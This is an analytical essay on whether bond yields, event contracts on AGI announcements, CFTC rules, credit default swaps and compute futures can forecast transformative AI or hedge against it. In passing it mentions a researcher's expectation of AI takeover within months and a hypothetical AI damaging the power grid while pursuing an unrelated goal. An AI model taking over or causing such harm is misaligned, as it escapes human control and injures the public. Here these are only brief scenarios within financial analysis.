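| Real rate investors would want without this risk | Chance that money becomes worthless within ten years |
|---|---|
| −1% | 32% |
| 0% | 25% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 2% | 9% |

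A negative rate is possible, since the ten-year real yield was below −1% as recently as March 2022. Workers who fear displacement would push it down again by saving more. If investors would still accept the 1.6% yield of the end of 2022 today, the chance is 12%. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports a newer yield of 2.95%, which barely changes these figures.

Yields on longer bonds are consistent with much higher probabilities. The thirty-year real yield averaged 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By the same method, investors could have believed there was up to a 55% chance that money would be worthless by 2056.

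### AGI that leaves money useful

The ceiling applies only to futures in which money loses its value, and AGI could arrive without that happening. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". If they are right, AGI already exists and money still has value, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI.

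In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain why that might continue. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an AI able to read every scan must still rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. On this view, AI could meet every definition in the table by 2030 yet add only a point or two to growth by 2036. With Chow and colleagues' cross-country estimate of 0.53 for γ, two extra points of growth would raise yields by 1.1 points, about as much as they rose last year, mostly for other reasons.

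Metaculus forecasters expect faster growth than that, but nothing close to 30%. Their median forecast for world economic growth is 7.4% a year five years after AGI, and they give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct by then. Only 35 people answered the growth question, and 168 answered the extinction question. If AGI arrived in November 2030 and growth jumped at once from 3% to 7.4%, average growth over the next ten years would be about 2.6 points higher. That would add 1.4 points to the ten-year yield if γ is 0.53, or 5.3 points if γ is 2. A yield of 2.91% could include the first increase but not the second.

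The same forecasters expect about 40% of American adults to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with nearly 60% now. People who expected this would probably save more, and yields would fall.

An investor can therefore expect AGI early and still buy the bond. Metaculus implies a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036, which is consistent with the 25% ceiling if AGI has at most a one in three chance of making money worthless by then. The ceiling conflicts with the views of people who are pessimistic, or wildly optimistic, about what follows AGI. For example, a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 and a 60% chance that it would then lead to extinction or limitless abundance by 2036 give a combined chance of 30%, which is above the ceiling. Lifland and colleagues do not give such a figure, but they write that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

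### Why a wrong price could last

The efficient-market argument assumes that if the 30% estimate is right, someone who knows this will trade on it until the price is correct.

There may be too few investors who expect transformative AI and can bet on it. One reader of Chow and colleagues' post argued that prices reflect only what traders have thought about, and that hardly any had estimated the probability of transformative AI. Others replied that many people at Jane Street, a trading firm, read the forums where such arguments appear. But another reader explained that Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. An employee who wanted to would have to leave and persuade somebody to provide hundreds of millions of dollars. A small group of believers would also have little effect if prices roughly average investors' beliefs in proportion to their wealth. If investors with 5%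 of the money see a 50% chance that money will be worthless in ten years, and the rest see no chance, the ten-year yield rises by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Anyone who does make the bet can lose a lot of money before being proved right. Traders often borrow to enlarge a position, so someone with $100 might sell short $300 of bonds that gain about 18% when yields fall by one point. The thirty-year Treasury yield fell from 5.664% on 5 October 2026 to 5.234% on 25 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). That trader would have lost about $23 in those seven weeks, while the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. A fall of two points would have wiped out the $100.

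Small investors can buy a fund that does the short selling for them. Chow and colleagues suggested several, including one with three times the exposure, which they calculated would return 162% if yields rose three percentage points. But these funds reset their exposure every day, so a holder loses money if yields swing widely and end where they began.

While waiting, a short seller also pays the bond's interest and a fee to its lender, and a professional investor may lose clients after two bad years. One reader described how yields could stop rising if the few investors open to the idea have already sold and everyone else stays sceptical for years. Anyone who expects this has a reason not to start the trade.

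Winnings may also be worth little when they arrive. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI comes within five years, in which case a trade earns $50, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case the trade loses $10. The average gain is $14. But if AGI makes the trader so rich that an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them as before, the $50 is worth only as much as $5 is now. After that adjustment, the trade loses $4 on average, so a well-informed trader would rationally decline it and the price would not move.

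A sudden catastrophe is worse for the trade because nobody has time to collect. Chow and colleagues accepted this but thought the objection applied only to someone who believed in a very fast takeover and was deeply sceptical about markets. Belief in a very fast takeover is now easier to find. By his own public account, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was or had been short thirty-year government bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote. He now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. On that timeline, a bond trader would need other people to agree with him within a few months to profit.

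Borrowing money and spending it avoids this problem, because the benefit comes now. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could do this to fund AI safety work. Someone who sees a 50% chance that money will be worthless within ten years, and would otherwise want a 1% return, should be willing to pay up to 8.2% a year above inflation. The government pays 2.91%, but a private borrower without collateral might pay 10%, or about 8% after inflation, and would have to start repaying next month. A foundation with savings can instead sell its bonds and spend the money. That may be the cheapest bet against the bond market, but a $10 billion sale would be only 0.06% of the $17 trillion that private investors held.

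These obstacles are most serious for extinction and extreme abundance, the outcomes the 25% ceiling concerns. So the ceiling is a good reason to doubt a 60% chance of either by 2036, but a weak reason to reject 30%. Forecasters are the better guide to when AI will reach a given ability, because bond yields may not respond to that at all.

### The trade against thirty-year bonds

Chow and colleagues proposed betting on higher yields in January 2023. The thirty-year real yield had ended 2022 at 1.6%. A trader who sold short a new thirty-year inflation-linked bond at that yield would have received $100 for it.

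| Date | Thirty-year real yield | Price of the bond, in constant purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | $100 |
| April 2026 | 2.66% | $80 |
| Late November 2026 | About 3.1% | $73 |

The last yield is an estimate. It adds the 0.60-point rise in the ordinary thirty-year yield between 27 February and 25 November to the thirty-year real yield's February average of 2.52%. This treats the whole rise as real, because Chinn found that most of the rise in ten-year yields was real. If a third of the rise was expected inflation, the bond would cost $76.

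The short seller would therefore have gained about $27 for every $100 sold, if the interest earned on the cash roughly covered the interest and inflation adjustments owed on the bond. Buying the S&P 500 instead would have returned about 90% over the same period, before dividends, and an investor who expected AI to do well had an obvious reason to do so.

The gain doesn't show that the 2023 argument was right. Real yields had already risen by about two percentage points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. The leading explanations for the later rise, of about 1.5 points, are expectations about the Federal Reserve and worries about government debt. If AI had caused all of it, that would correspond to investors adding a 36% chance that money will be worthless within thirty years. In the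 forum post's model, even odds of transformative AI by 2027 would have raised real yields by 13 points.

Treasury yields moved in both directions in November 2026 while forecasters were revising their dates for advanced AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November. The AI Futures Project published its new forecast on 10 November, so a believer in the trade might cite the rise as support. The nominal thirty-year yield then fell on eight trading days in a row, by almost a quarter of a percentage point in total. During that fall, on 18 November, Mowshowitz published a long round-up of people who had just revised their dates.

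## Can event contracts show when advanced AI will arrive?

Many things move bond yields, and AI may be only a small one. The price of a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by a certain date should be easier to interpret, because the payout depends only on that event. The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts of roughly this kind. In April 2026, Kalshi traders were paying about 62 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if OpenAI announced AGI before 2029.

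### An announcement as the trigger

An American exchange can list a new event contract without prior approval by certifying to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts, that the contract complies with the law. Every YES has a matching NO, so if one trader buys YES at 62 cents, another buys NO at 38 cents. The clearing house holds the full dollar as collateral until the question is resolved, but holders can sell to someone else before then. Polymarket works similarly, with digital tokens instead of dollars.

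The contracts pay when a company announces that it has built AGI, not when a machine reaches some level of ability. A contract on OpenAI's announcement would pay nothing if OpenAI built AGI and did not announce it, or if another laboratory built it first. It would pay in full if OpenAI announced AGI, even if most outside researchers disagreed.

Exchanges have a good reason to settle these contracts on announcements. An announcement has a date and a public text, while researchers have no agreed test for AGI. Metaculus can use an elaborate test because nobody loses money if the judges get it wrong, but an exchange needs a result that the losing side will accept. In a comment letter to the CFTC, PTG (2026) argued that settlement should rest on "objective, verifiable data", and an announcement comes closer to that than an opinion about a system's intelligence.

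The price therefore combines beliefs about the technology with beliefs about the company:

price = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Two traders who disagree completely about AI can arrive at the same figure.

| Trader | Chance that OpenAI has AGI by the date | Chance of an announcement if it does | Chance of an announcement if it doesn't | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
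| Expects AGI and a cautious company | 50% | 70% | 10% | 40 cents |
| Doubts AGI and expects a boastful company | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40 cents |

A company may announce AGI, or stay quiet about it, for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Claiming to have AGI could attract buyers for OpenAI's planned share sale, but it could also bring lawsuits from shareholders who later decided the claim was false. A company that fears regulation also has a reason to stay quiet.

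Announcements can also be ambiguous, as with OpenAI president Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there." A holder of YES could argue that a company's president speaks for the company. A holder of NO could reply that he gave a personal opinion in conversation, and that OpenAI would mark the real event with a formal statement. Unless the rules say whose words count and in what form, whoever resolves the contract has to decide.

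On Polymarket's international exchange, holders of a separate digital token have the final vote on disputed contracts. In 2025 they had to settle a contract, with well over $100 million in trading, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. He had appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers that several news outlets called a suit, but the token holders decided that he had not worn one. Contracts on AGI could be even harder to settle, because people agree far less about what AGI is than about what a suit is.

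### The ladder of dates

Exchanges usually list one contract for each of several deadlines. The difference between two contracts' prices should be the chance that the event happens between their deadlines. In April 2026, Kalshi's prices were roughly 17 cents for an announcement before 2027, 62 cents for one before 2029, and 62 cents for one before 2031.

Read literally, these prices imply a 45% chance of an announcement in 2027 or 2028 and no chance of one in 2029 or 2030. It is hard to imagine anyone believing that. The prices also imply a 17% chance in 2026, so if that year passed without an announcement, the chance for the next two years would be 54% (45 out of the remaining 83). If the chance for 2029 and 2030 were also 54%, given no announcement before then, the last rung would cost about 83 cents.

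A trader could have profited from the flat step almost without risk by buying YES on "before 2031" for 62 cents and NO on "before 2029" for 38 cents, a total of one dollar. If the announcement comes before 2029, the YES pays a dollar. If it comes after 2030 or never, the NO pays a dollar. If it comes in 2029 or 2030, both pay, and the trader gets two dollars.

Few traders bothered, because the likely profit was too small to be worth a professional's time. Open interest in these contracts, the number still outstanding, was a few thousand dollars or less. The dollar spent on each pair might be tied up until the end of 2028, which at a safe interest rate of 4.86% costs up to 12 cents in today's money. A 21% chance of a second dollar in 2029 or 2030 is worth about 17 cents today. That leaves roughly five cents for each pair, or $50 for a thousand pairs, before exchange fees.

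### The cost of waiting

Having to wait for payment makes both YES and NO contracts worth less to buyers. Because the two prices must add up to a dollar, a lower NO price means a higher YES price. For unlikely events, this upward effect on the YES price is much larger than the downward effect of YES buyers having to wait.

Suppose an event four years away has a true chance of 20% and the exchange pays no interest. At an interest rate of 4.86% a year, a dollar in four years is worth 82.7 cents now. A trader who knows the true chance will pay at most 80% of that, or 66 cents, for NO, and so won't push YES below 34 cents. The same trader will pay at most 16.5 cents for YES. Between 16.5 and 34 cents, the trader has no reason to buy either side, so optimists can keep the price at 34 cents for years. If the true chance is only 2%, YES can still trade at 19 cents.

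The table applies the same calculation to the April ladder. Each range covers the beliefs at which a trader would leave the price alone.

| Contract | Price in April 2026 | Beliefs consistent with the price if collateral earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 17 cents | 14–18% |
| Before 2029 | 62 cents | 57–71% |
| Before 2031 | 62 cents | 52–78% |

The upper ends for the two later dates are a little too high, because an early announcement would pay YES holders before the deadline. Even so, the price of the nearest contract gives a fairly precise estimate of what its traders believe, while the price of the furthest gives only a vague one. For a question about the 2030s, the price would give very little information about traders' beliefs.

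Interest on collateral solves most of this problem. In the 20% example, an exchange that paid 4% a year on the money each side put up would narrow the gap from 16.5–34 cents to 19–23 cents. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it would pay about 4% on both cash and open positions, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for holding certain long-dated contracts. The exchanges can lower these rates at any time, so a trader who buys a five-year contract today doesn't know how much the exchange will pay over that time.

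If Kalshi was still paying 4% interest in April, the trade on the flat step would have earned about $150 for a thousand pairs instead of $50. In that case, the cost of waiting explains almost none of the missing 21 cents. A better explanation is that almost nobody was trading the "before 2031" contract, so its price reflected the views of the last few people who had looked at it.

### People who know first

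Executives and staff at an AI company learn of an announcement before anyone else. Federal law lets traders make contracts on an event partly because it is "beyond the control of the parties". An announcement doesn't meet that condition if the announcer, or someone who can influence the announcement, holds a position. At April's trading volumes, no sensible company would time a major announcement to win a few thousand dollars, but an employee might be tempted to trade on advance knowledge of the date.

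CFTC rules already forbid traders to misuse confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. CFTC chairman Selig (2026) attached a speech on insider trading in prediction markets to his April testimony to Congress. Enforcement should become easier from 29 January 2027, when a new rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

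In the last few days before an announcement, an insider who breaks the rules makes the price more accurate, as the fraternity brothers did in the market on Jeff Bezos and the Super Bowl. But no insider knows the date of an announcement several years away. Staff at AI companies know how their own unreleased models are progressing, which is probably the best evidence anyone has about when AGI will arrive. Employees who keep their employer's secrets can't trade on that knowledge, so outsiders set the price of long-dated contracts.

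The possibility of insider trading is another reason the market is so small. Anyone who sells YES on an announcement may be selling to someone who has seen the draft press release, so a careful seller will ask for a higher price or stay out.

### Using the contracts as a hedge

A translation agency might expect to lose $500,000 in profit if AGI arrives before 2029. A contract bought at 62 cents gains only 38 cents if it pays out. To offset the loss, the agency would have to buy about 1.3 million contracts for $816,000, and it would lose all of that money if OpenAI made no announcement in time. Only 3,000 contracts are outstanding, less than a quarter of one percent of what the agency needs, and its order would drive the price up long before it was filled.

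Cover to the end of 2026 was cheaper, at about $102,000 for the same gain, but it would have lasted less than nine months.

Even in a deeper market, the translation agency would face basis risk that is hard to reduce. It loses customers when machine translation becomes good enough, which could happen years before or after a company announces AGI. In 2023, the CFTC made a related argument against Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. It considered them poor hedges because they paid all or nothing, settled only every two years, and depended on an event whose economic effects were too indirect. A federal judge overturned the CFTC's order in September 2024 on the ground that elections are neither gaming nor unlawful activity, but she didn't rule on whether the contracts were useful. The all-or-nothing objection applies at least as well to a contract on AGI, since displacement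 would probably be gradual.

Other event contracts attract far more money. Sports contracts alone reached about $6 billion in volume across 1.55 million customer accounts in December 2025, and contracts that combine several events added more than half a billion dollars, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). Volume counts every trade, so it can't be compared directly with open interest, which counts only outstanding contracts, but the AGI market is small by any measure.

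Contracts on laws may be more useful to businesses. The CFTC cites contracts on whether a bill will pass or a tariff will be in force, and says firms cannot hedge these risks well in the share, interest rate or commodity markets. A data centre developer that stood to lose $10 million from a state moratorium could buy a contract that pays out if the moratorium becomes law. The contract's terms would be clear because a statute has a text and a date, and the developer's loss would follow closely from the law's passage. The developer would still need to find someone willing to take the other side of a $10 million contract.

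### The rule of 4 December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on event contracts that involve certain sensitive activities. The underlying law, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, lets the agency prohibit a contract it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule. A company's announcement of AGI is none of these, so the rule does not affect the AGI contracts. They must still meet the ordinary requirements, including the ban on listing contracts that are easy to manipulate.

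The new rule replaces a stricter one. Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that since 2011 the regulation has said an exchange "shall not list for trading" a contract involving the listed activities. The CFTC proposed adding further prohibitions in 2024 but withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Under the new rule, the agency must instead judge each contract, or group of similar contracts, on factors including its hedging value, the clarity of its settlement, and the risks of manipulation and of insiders misusing confidential information.

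EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) sets out the agency's timetable. A review must begin within 10 days of listing. The exchange receives the agency's written concerns by day 15 and can reply by day 30, for instance by offering to change the contract. The staff may make a recommendation by day 60, the exchange can answer it by day 70, and the commissioners may issue an order by day 90. If they don't, the contract may continue trading. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

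Trading can continue during the review. The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), explains that the agency can ask an exchange to suspend trading but cannot compel it to. If the agency then prohibits the contract, holders have their positions closed out, so a firm that had bought protection could lose it three months later.

Critics think the CFTC has given up power that Congress meant it to use. Eight senators had asked it to prohibit contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sports outright. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the law. The trading firm Susquehanna argued that the agency should be able to prohibit particular contracts but should avoid blanket bans. The final rule is close to what Susquehanna wanted. For contracts on violence,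 the rule may differ little from a ban in practice, because the CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

### A contract on an AI-caused attack

Whether the rule covers a contract on an AI-caused disaster depends on what triggers the payout. Gayed explains that under the final rule, a contract involves an activity only if something that happens within the activity determines settlement, not if the activity merely affects the result. Several examples in the June proposal are close to what a buyer worried about AI might want.

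| What the contract pays on | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack by a politically motivated group that shuts down New York's power transmission for more than 24 hours | Involves terrorism; very likely prohibited |
| A shutdown of New York's power transmission for more than 24 hours, whatever the cause | Probably involves terrorism, since an attack is one possible cause |
| The same shutdown, if a storm or equipment failure causes it | Outside the rule |
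| Total reported losses from cybercrime in a year | Probably allowed, by analogy with crime rates |
| The closing price of a traded energy contract | Outside the rule |
| A law that restricts AI | Outside the rule |

The first row is the CFTC's own example, except that it omits the requirement that the American cybersecurity agency attribute the attack to such a group. Adding "using AI" to the wording would not change the answer. The proposal is slightly inconsistent, since it describes terrorism as happening outside the United States but sets its example in New York. This makes little difference, because an attack on the American power grid would be unlawful anyway.

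The second row is the most important for hedging. An exchange cannot avoid the rule just by leaving the cause out of the contract. If terrorism, war or assassination is one way a neutrally worded event could come about, the CFTC will treat the contract as involving that activity, unless the terms exclude it in enough detail. In the agency's example, a contract on whether a foreign leader is out of office by some date involves assassination. The contract becomes acceptable if it pays only for electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death.

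If a power company worried about an attack followed that advice, it could buy a contract on blackouts caused by storms and faulty equipment, but the contract would pay nothing after an attack. Wording the contract to satisfy the regulator would therefore create the basis risk that the company wanted to avoid.

Contracts on measured quantities may avoid this problem. In the CFTC's view, a contract on how much crude oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz does not involve war, even though fighting there would change the figure, because the contract settles on a measurement of commercial shipping. But in its view a contract on whether a particular foreign facility is still working does involve war, because a military strike could shut the facility down. A contract on the number of megawatt-hours delivered in New York in July looks more like the oil contract, while one on whether the city's transmission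 lines are running looks more like the facility contract. An insurer or utility would prefer the megawatt-hours contract anyway, because its payment can rise with the size of the shortfall.

The same reasoning favours contracts on crime totals over contracts on single crimes. The CFTC thinks contracts on crime rates over a wide area and a long period are useful for insurance and economic planning, and give nobody a reason to commit a particular crime. A contract on total yearly losses from AI-assisted fraud would probably qualify. Banks could use it to hedge against a gradual rise in fraud, but it would be nearly useless against one catastrophic attack on a single firm.

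A contract limited to disasters that an AI caused without human direction might fall outside the CFTC's rule on contracts involving terrorism or unlawful activity. The CFTC's definition of terrorism requires some coercion or intimidation and a connection to political or social groups or ideologies. Both would be missing if a system damaged the grid while pursuing an unrelated goal. It is also unclear whether the system's behaviour would count as unlawful activity, since criminal law applies to people and companies, and perhaps none of them had broken it. But the contract would be very hard to settle, because investigators would have to establish that no person had directed the system, which could take months or prove impossible. The CFTC counts unclear settlement against a contract it reviews.

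### Why regulators object to betting on attacks

The CFTC gives three main reasons for its hostility to contracts on violence. Someone planning an attack could buy NO to make it look unlikely and draw attention away from the target. Someone could buy YES and then carry out the attack to collect the payout. People who learn of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it. The agency adds that those with real knowledge of military or intelligence matters cannot legally trade, so the price would mostly reflect guesses.

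The weight of the first two reasons depends on the size of the market. Moving a price is cheap when there are only a few hundred dollars of orders to trade against, so a small market is easy to use for deception, though perhaps few officials would pay attention to it. Profiting from an attack requires a large market. An attacker who buys YES at 10 cents and wants to gain $1 million must find sellers who will put up $1 million. A power company that wants $1 million of cover needs sellers to put up the same amount, so any market deep enough to be useful as a hedge is also deep enough to reward an attacker.

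Ordinary insurance limits this danger by paying only people who have suffered a loss, so an arsonist cannot profit by insuring a stranger's house. Event contracts pay anyone who bought them, which lets outsiders contribute information but also profit from harm. An exchange could restrict a contract to firms with a proven exposure, as ErisX proposed in 2020 for football contracts aimed at licensed sportsbooks and other businesses tied to the sport. But if only hedgers could trade on one side, the price would reflect less of what informed outsiders believe.

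The main precedent for a market on violence is the Policy Analysis Market, which never opened. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding it in 2003, and the economist Robin Hanson helped to design it. Traders would have bought and sold contracts on political and military developments in the Middle East. The market's purpose was forecasting, and the planned stakes were far too small for hedging. Most of the contracts would have concerned matters such as economic growth and political stability, but sample screens on the project's website mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king.

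On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan publicly condemned the project as a market in terror. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, soon left the government. Hanson has argued that the condemnation rested on a handful of examples and that the stakes were too small to give terrorists a worthwhile reward. Nobody ever traded on the market, so there is no evidence on whether its prices would have helped intelligence analysts or whether anyone would have tried to mislead them.

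## Can long-dated derivatives protect firms, workers and governments?

The last of Kalshi's AGI contracts expires at the end of 2030, and few people trade them. Banks and exchanges sell far larger amounts of other derivatives, which are contracts whose payment depends on the price or level of something else, and some of these last for decades.

An *option* gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a set date. Someone might pay $12 for the right to buy a $100 share at $100 within a year. If the share rises to $180, the option is worth $80. If the share falls, the buyer loses only the $12. Exchange-traded options on single American companies last at most 39 months, and those on the S&P 500 last about five years.

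A *future* fixes a price today for a purchase on a later date. The buyer pays no premium, but both sides deposit margin, a sum meant to cover a few days' losses. Money then moves between them every day as the price changes. Oil futures run about ten years ahead, but most trading is in contracts that expire within about a year.

In a *swap*, two parties agree to exchange payments on set dates, usually a fixed sum for one that varies. A company whose loan has a variable interest rate might pay a bank 4% a year and receive the short-term rate in return. Banks arrange swaps privately, and some interest-rate swaps last fifty years. A contract could therefore run past most forecast dates for AGI if both sides agreed. It is harder to find someone who will commit for that long to payments tied to AI's effects.

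### Renewing short contracts

A buyer who wants long protection can buy a short contract and replace it each time it expires, but with options this costs more than buying one long contract. If a $100 share moves by about 30% in a typical year, the standard pricing formula, ignoring interest, gives about $12 for a one-year option to buy it at today's price and $26 for a five-year one. Five one-year options in a row would cost about $60. The short options pay out more often because each one starts from that year's price. But a buyer who only cares about the share price after five years is paying for single-year gains that later losses may cancel.

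Renewing short contracts also leaves a firm exposed when bad news arrives before the loss. Suppose a firm buys a one-year contract each year that pays $10 million if AI destroys its market that year. The chance is 2% at first, so the contract costs a little over $200,000. In the third year, a new AI model raises the chance for the following year to 40%. The current contract expires without paying because the loss hasn't happened yet, and the next one costs over $4 million. A five-year contract bought at the start for perhaps $1 million would still be in force.

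Even a sound hedge can fail for lack of cash. In the early 1990s the American oil business of Metallgesellschaft, a German industrial group, promised customers fuel at fixed prices for up to ten years and hedged with futures that expired within months. When oil prices fell in late 1993, the promises became more valuable to the company, but it would collect that profit over a decade and had to pay the losses on the futures immediately. The parent company closed the positions and lost more than $1 billion.

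### What the existing AI contracts cover

| Contract | When it pays | Who has a matching loss | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option on an AI company's shares | The share price passes a set level | Holders of the shares, or people who lose when the company gains | About 3 years |
| Credit default swap on a data-centre builder | The builder defaults | Its lenders and suppliers | Usually 5 years |
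| Future on computing power (planned) | The rent on a particular chip changes | AI developers and the firms that rent out chips | 3 years |
| Event contract on AGI | A company makes an announcement | Hardly anyone | About 4 years |

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's bonds. The buyer pays a yearly fee, quoted in basis points, and if the company defaults, the seller pays the difference between the bonds' face value and their value after the default. Dealers began quoting these swaps on several AI companies recently. According to IFR, a bond-market publication, a market for swaps on CoreWeave formed in late September 2025 and one for swaps on Nvidia that November. Treasury & Risk (2026) reports that six dealers were quoting swaps on Alphabet at the end of 2025, up from one in July.

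Traders favoured Oracle credit default swaps as the purest bet against the AI boom because Oracle was borrowing heavily and had a weaker credit rating than Microsoft or Alphabet (*Boom in Oracle CDS Market Shows Investors Want Hedge Against AI Crash*, Treasury & Risk, 2025). They traded about $9.2 billion of these swaps in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, up from $410 million a year earlier, according to Barclays figures in the same article. The buyers included banks that had made construction loans tied to Oracle's data centres.

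If investors expect to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the usual assumption, the yearly chance of default is roughly the fee divided by 0.6.

| Date | Yearly fee to insure $100 of Oracle bonds | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | $1.11 | 9% |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.88 | 21% |
| 4 December 2026 | $3.85 | 27% |

Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) gives the October fee and puts the fee for CoreWeave above $10, and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* gives the December fee. These market-based probabilities reflect how much investors fear a default as well as how likely it is.

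A buyer can profit without a default. Someone who insured $10 million of Oracle bonds in November 2025 has paid $111,000 in fees and could now sell the remaining four years of cover for a gain of roughly $900,000.

In Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky thought the surge came from investors buying swaps so they could safely hold more of the companies' bonds, rather than from fear of default. That was plausible in December 2025, but it is much less so now that Oracle's 2031 bonds yield 8.47%, since investors keen to own the bonds would not have let their price fall so far.

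These swaps are a good hedge for a bank that lent money to build a data centre, and a possible one for a county whose budget depends on taxing it. But they can also pay for reasons other than disappointing AI. The fee for swaps on Oracle's debt hit an earlier record in July 2026, while traders were working out how cheap, open Chinese models would affect profits from renting out computing power, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Cheap models might also displace workers, so the swaps could pay in a year of displacement, but no worker could count on it.

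### Futures on computing power

AI developers rent much of their computing power by the hour. CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, planned to launch two contracts on 5 October 2026, one tracking the rent on Nvidia's H100 chips and the other the rent on its B200 chips. Each contract represents a month's rent. The contracts would settle in cash and run up to three years ahead.

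Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour, or $2,190 for a month of 730 hours, and a start-up will need a thousand of them next June. It buys a thousand June contracts at that price. If the rent rises to $4, the contracts gain $730,000, which covers the start-up's extra cost. If its own supplier charges $5 while the contracts settle at $4, the gain covers only half the extra cost. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* attributes such mismatches to differences in chip, location and rental terms.

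CME's compute futures have not started trading. The CFTC extended its review in September (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, provided no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is unlikely before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has complained that Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

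The CFTC's main worry is the index. Most companies rent chips under private agreements, so the index publisher, Silicon Data, sees only part of the market, and a few large suppliers dominate that market. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the agency that trades on short-term rental platforms are so small that moving the index would be cheap. A trader could lose a little by overpaying to rent chips and make far more on futures. The trading firm DRW also has a conflict of interest, because it backs Silicon Data and plans to trade contracts based on its index. In *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026), DRW's founder, Don Wilson, argues that hedging with such contracts would make it cheaper for AI companies to raise capital.

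If the contracts do trade, their prices will contain some information about AI. A trader who finds oil futures expensive can buy oil now, store it and sell the future, which ties the futures price to the current price. Nobody can store an idle hour on a chip, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, so a three-year price would be closer to a forecast of rents. But a forecast of lower H100 rents could reflect either a collapse in demand for AI or newer chips making the H100 obsolete. Displacement could push rents either way, since more work for AI requires more chips while better software requires fewer, so the contract would not help a translator hedge against losing work to AI.

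### Shiller's markets for income

In *Macro Markets* (1993), the economist Robert Shiller proposed markets that would let people hedge income directly by trading claims on national income and on its components, such as pay. Each claim would give its owner payments proportional to that income forever. Shiller thought these markets might become much larger than the stock market. He repeated the case in NBER's *Institutions for Managing Risks to Living Standards*, arguing that hedging with a contract on the risk itself is much better than relying on existing assets that only roughly follow it.

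His futures on these claims never expire, so nobody has to renew them. Each day the seller pays the buyer

(*f* today − *f* yesterday) + (*d* − *r* × *f* yesterday)

and if the result is negative, the buyer pays the seller. Here *f* is the price of the claim, *d* is the day's income on it and *r* is the day's interest rate. A person who depends on the income would sell. Suppose the claim pays 100 a year and investors want a return four percentage points above its growth, which makes it worth 100 ÷ 0.04 = 2,500. If they come to expect that AI will permanently reduce pay by 10%, the price drops to 2,250 and the seller collects 250. Invested at the same return, that replaces the missing 10 a year for good. The seller also collects when the news arrives, which closes the gap that short contracts leave.

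Crypto exchanges later made perpetual futures popular, and the CFTC has asked for comments on perpetual futures on computing power, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). For workers, the problem is the size of the position. Someone who earns $60,000 a year would have to sell claims worth $1.5 million, and if the price of those claims rose 5%, they would owe $75,000, more than a year's pay.

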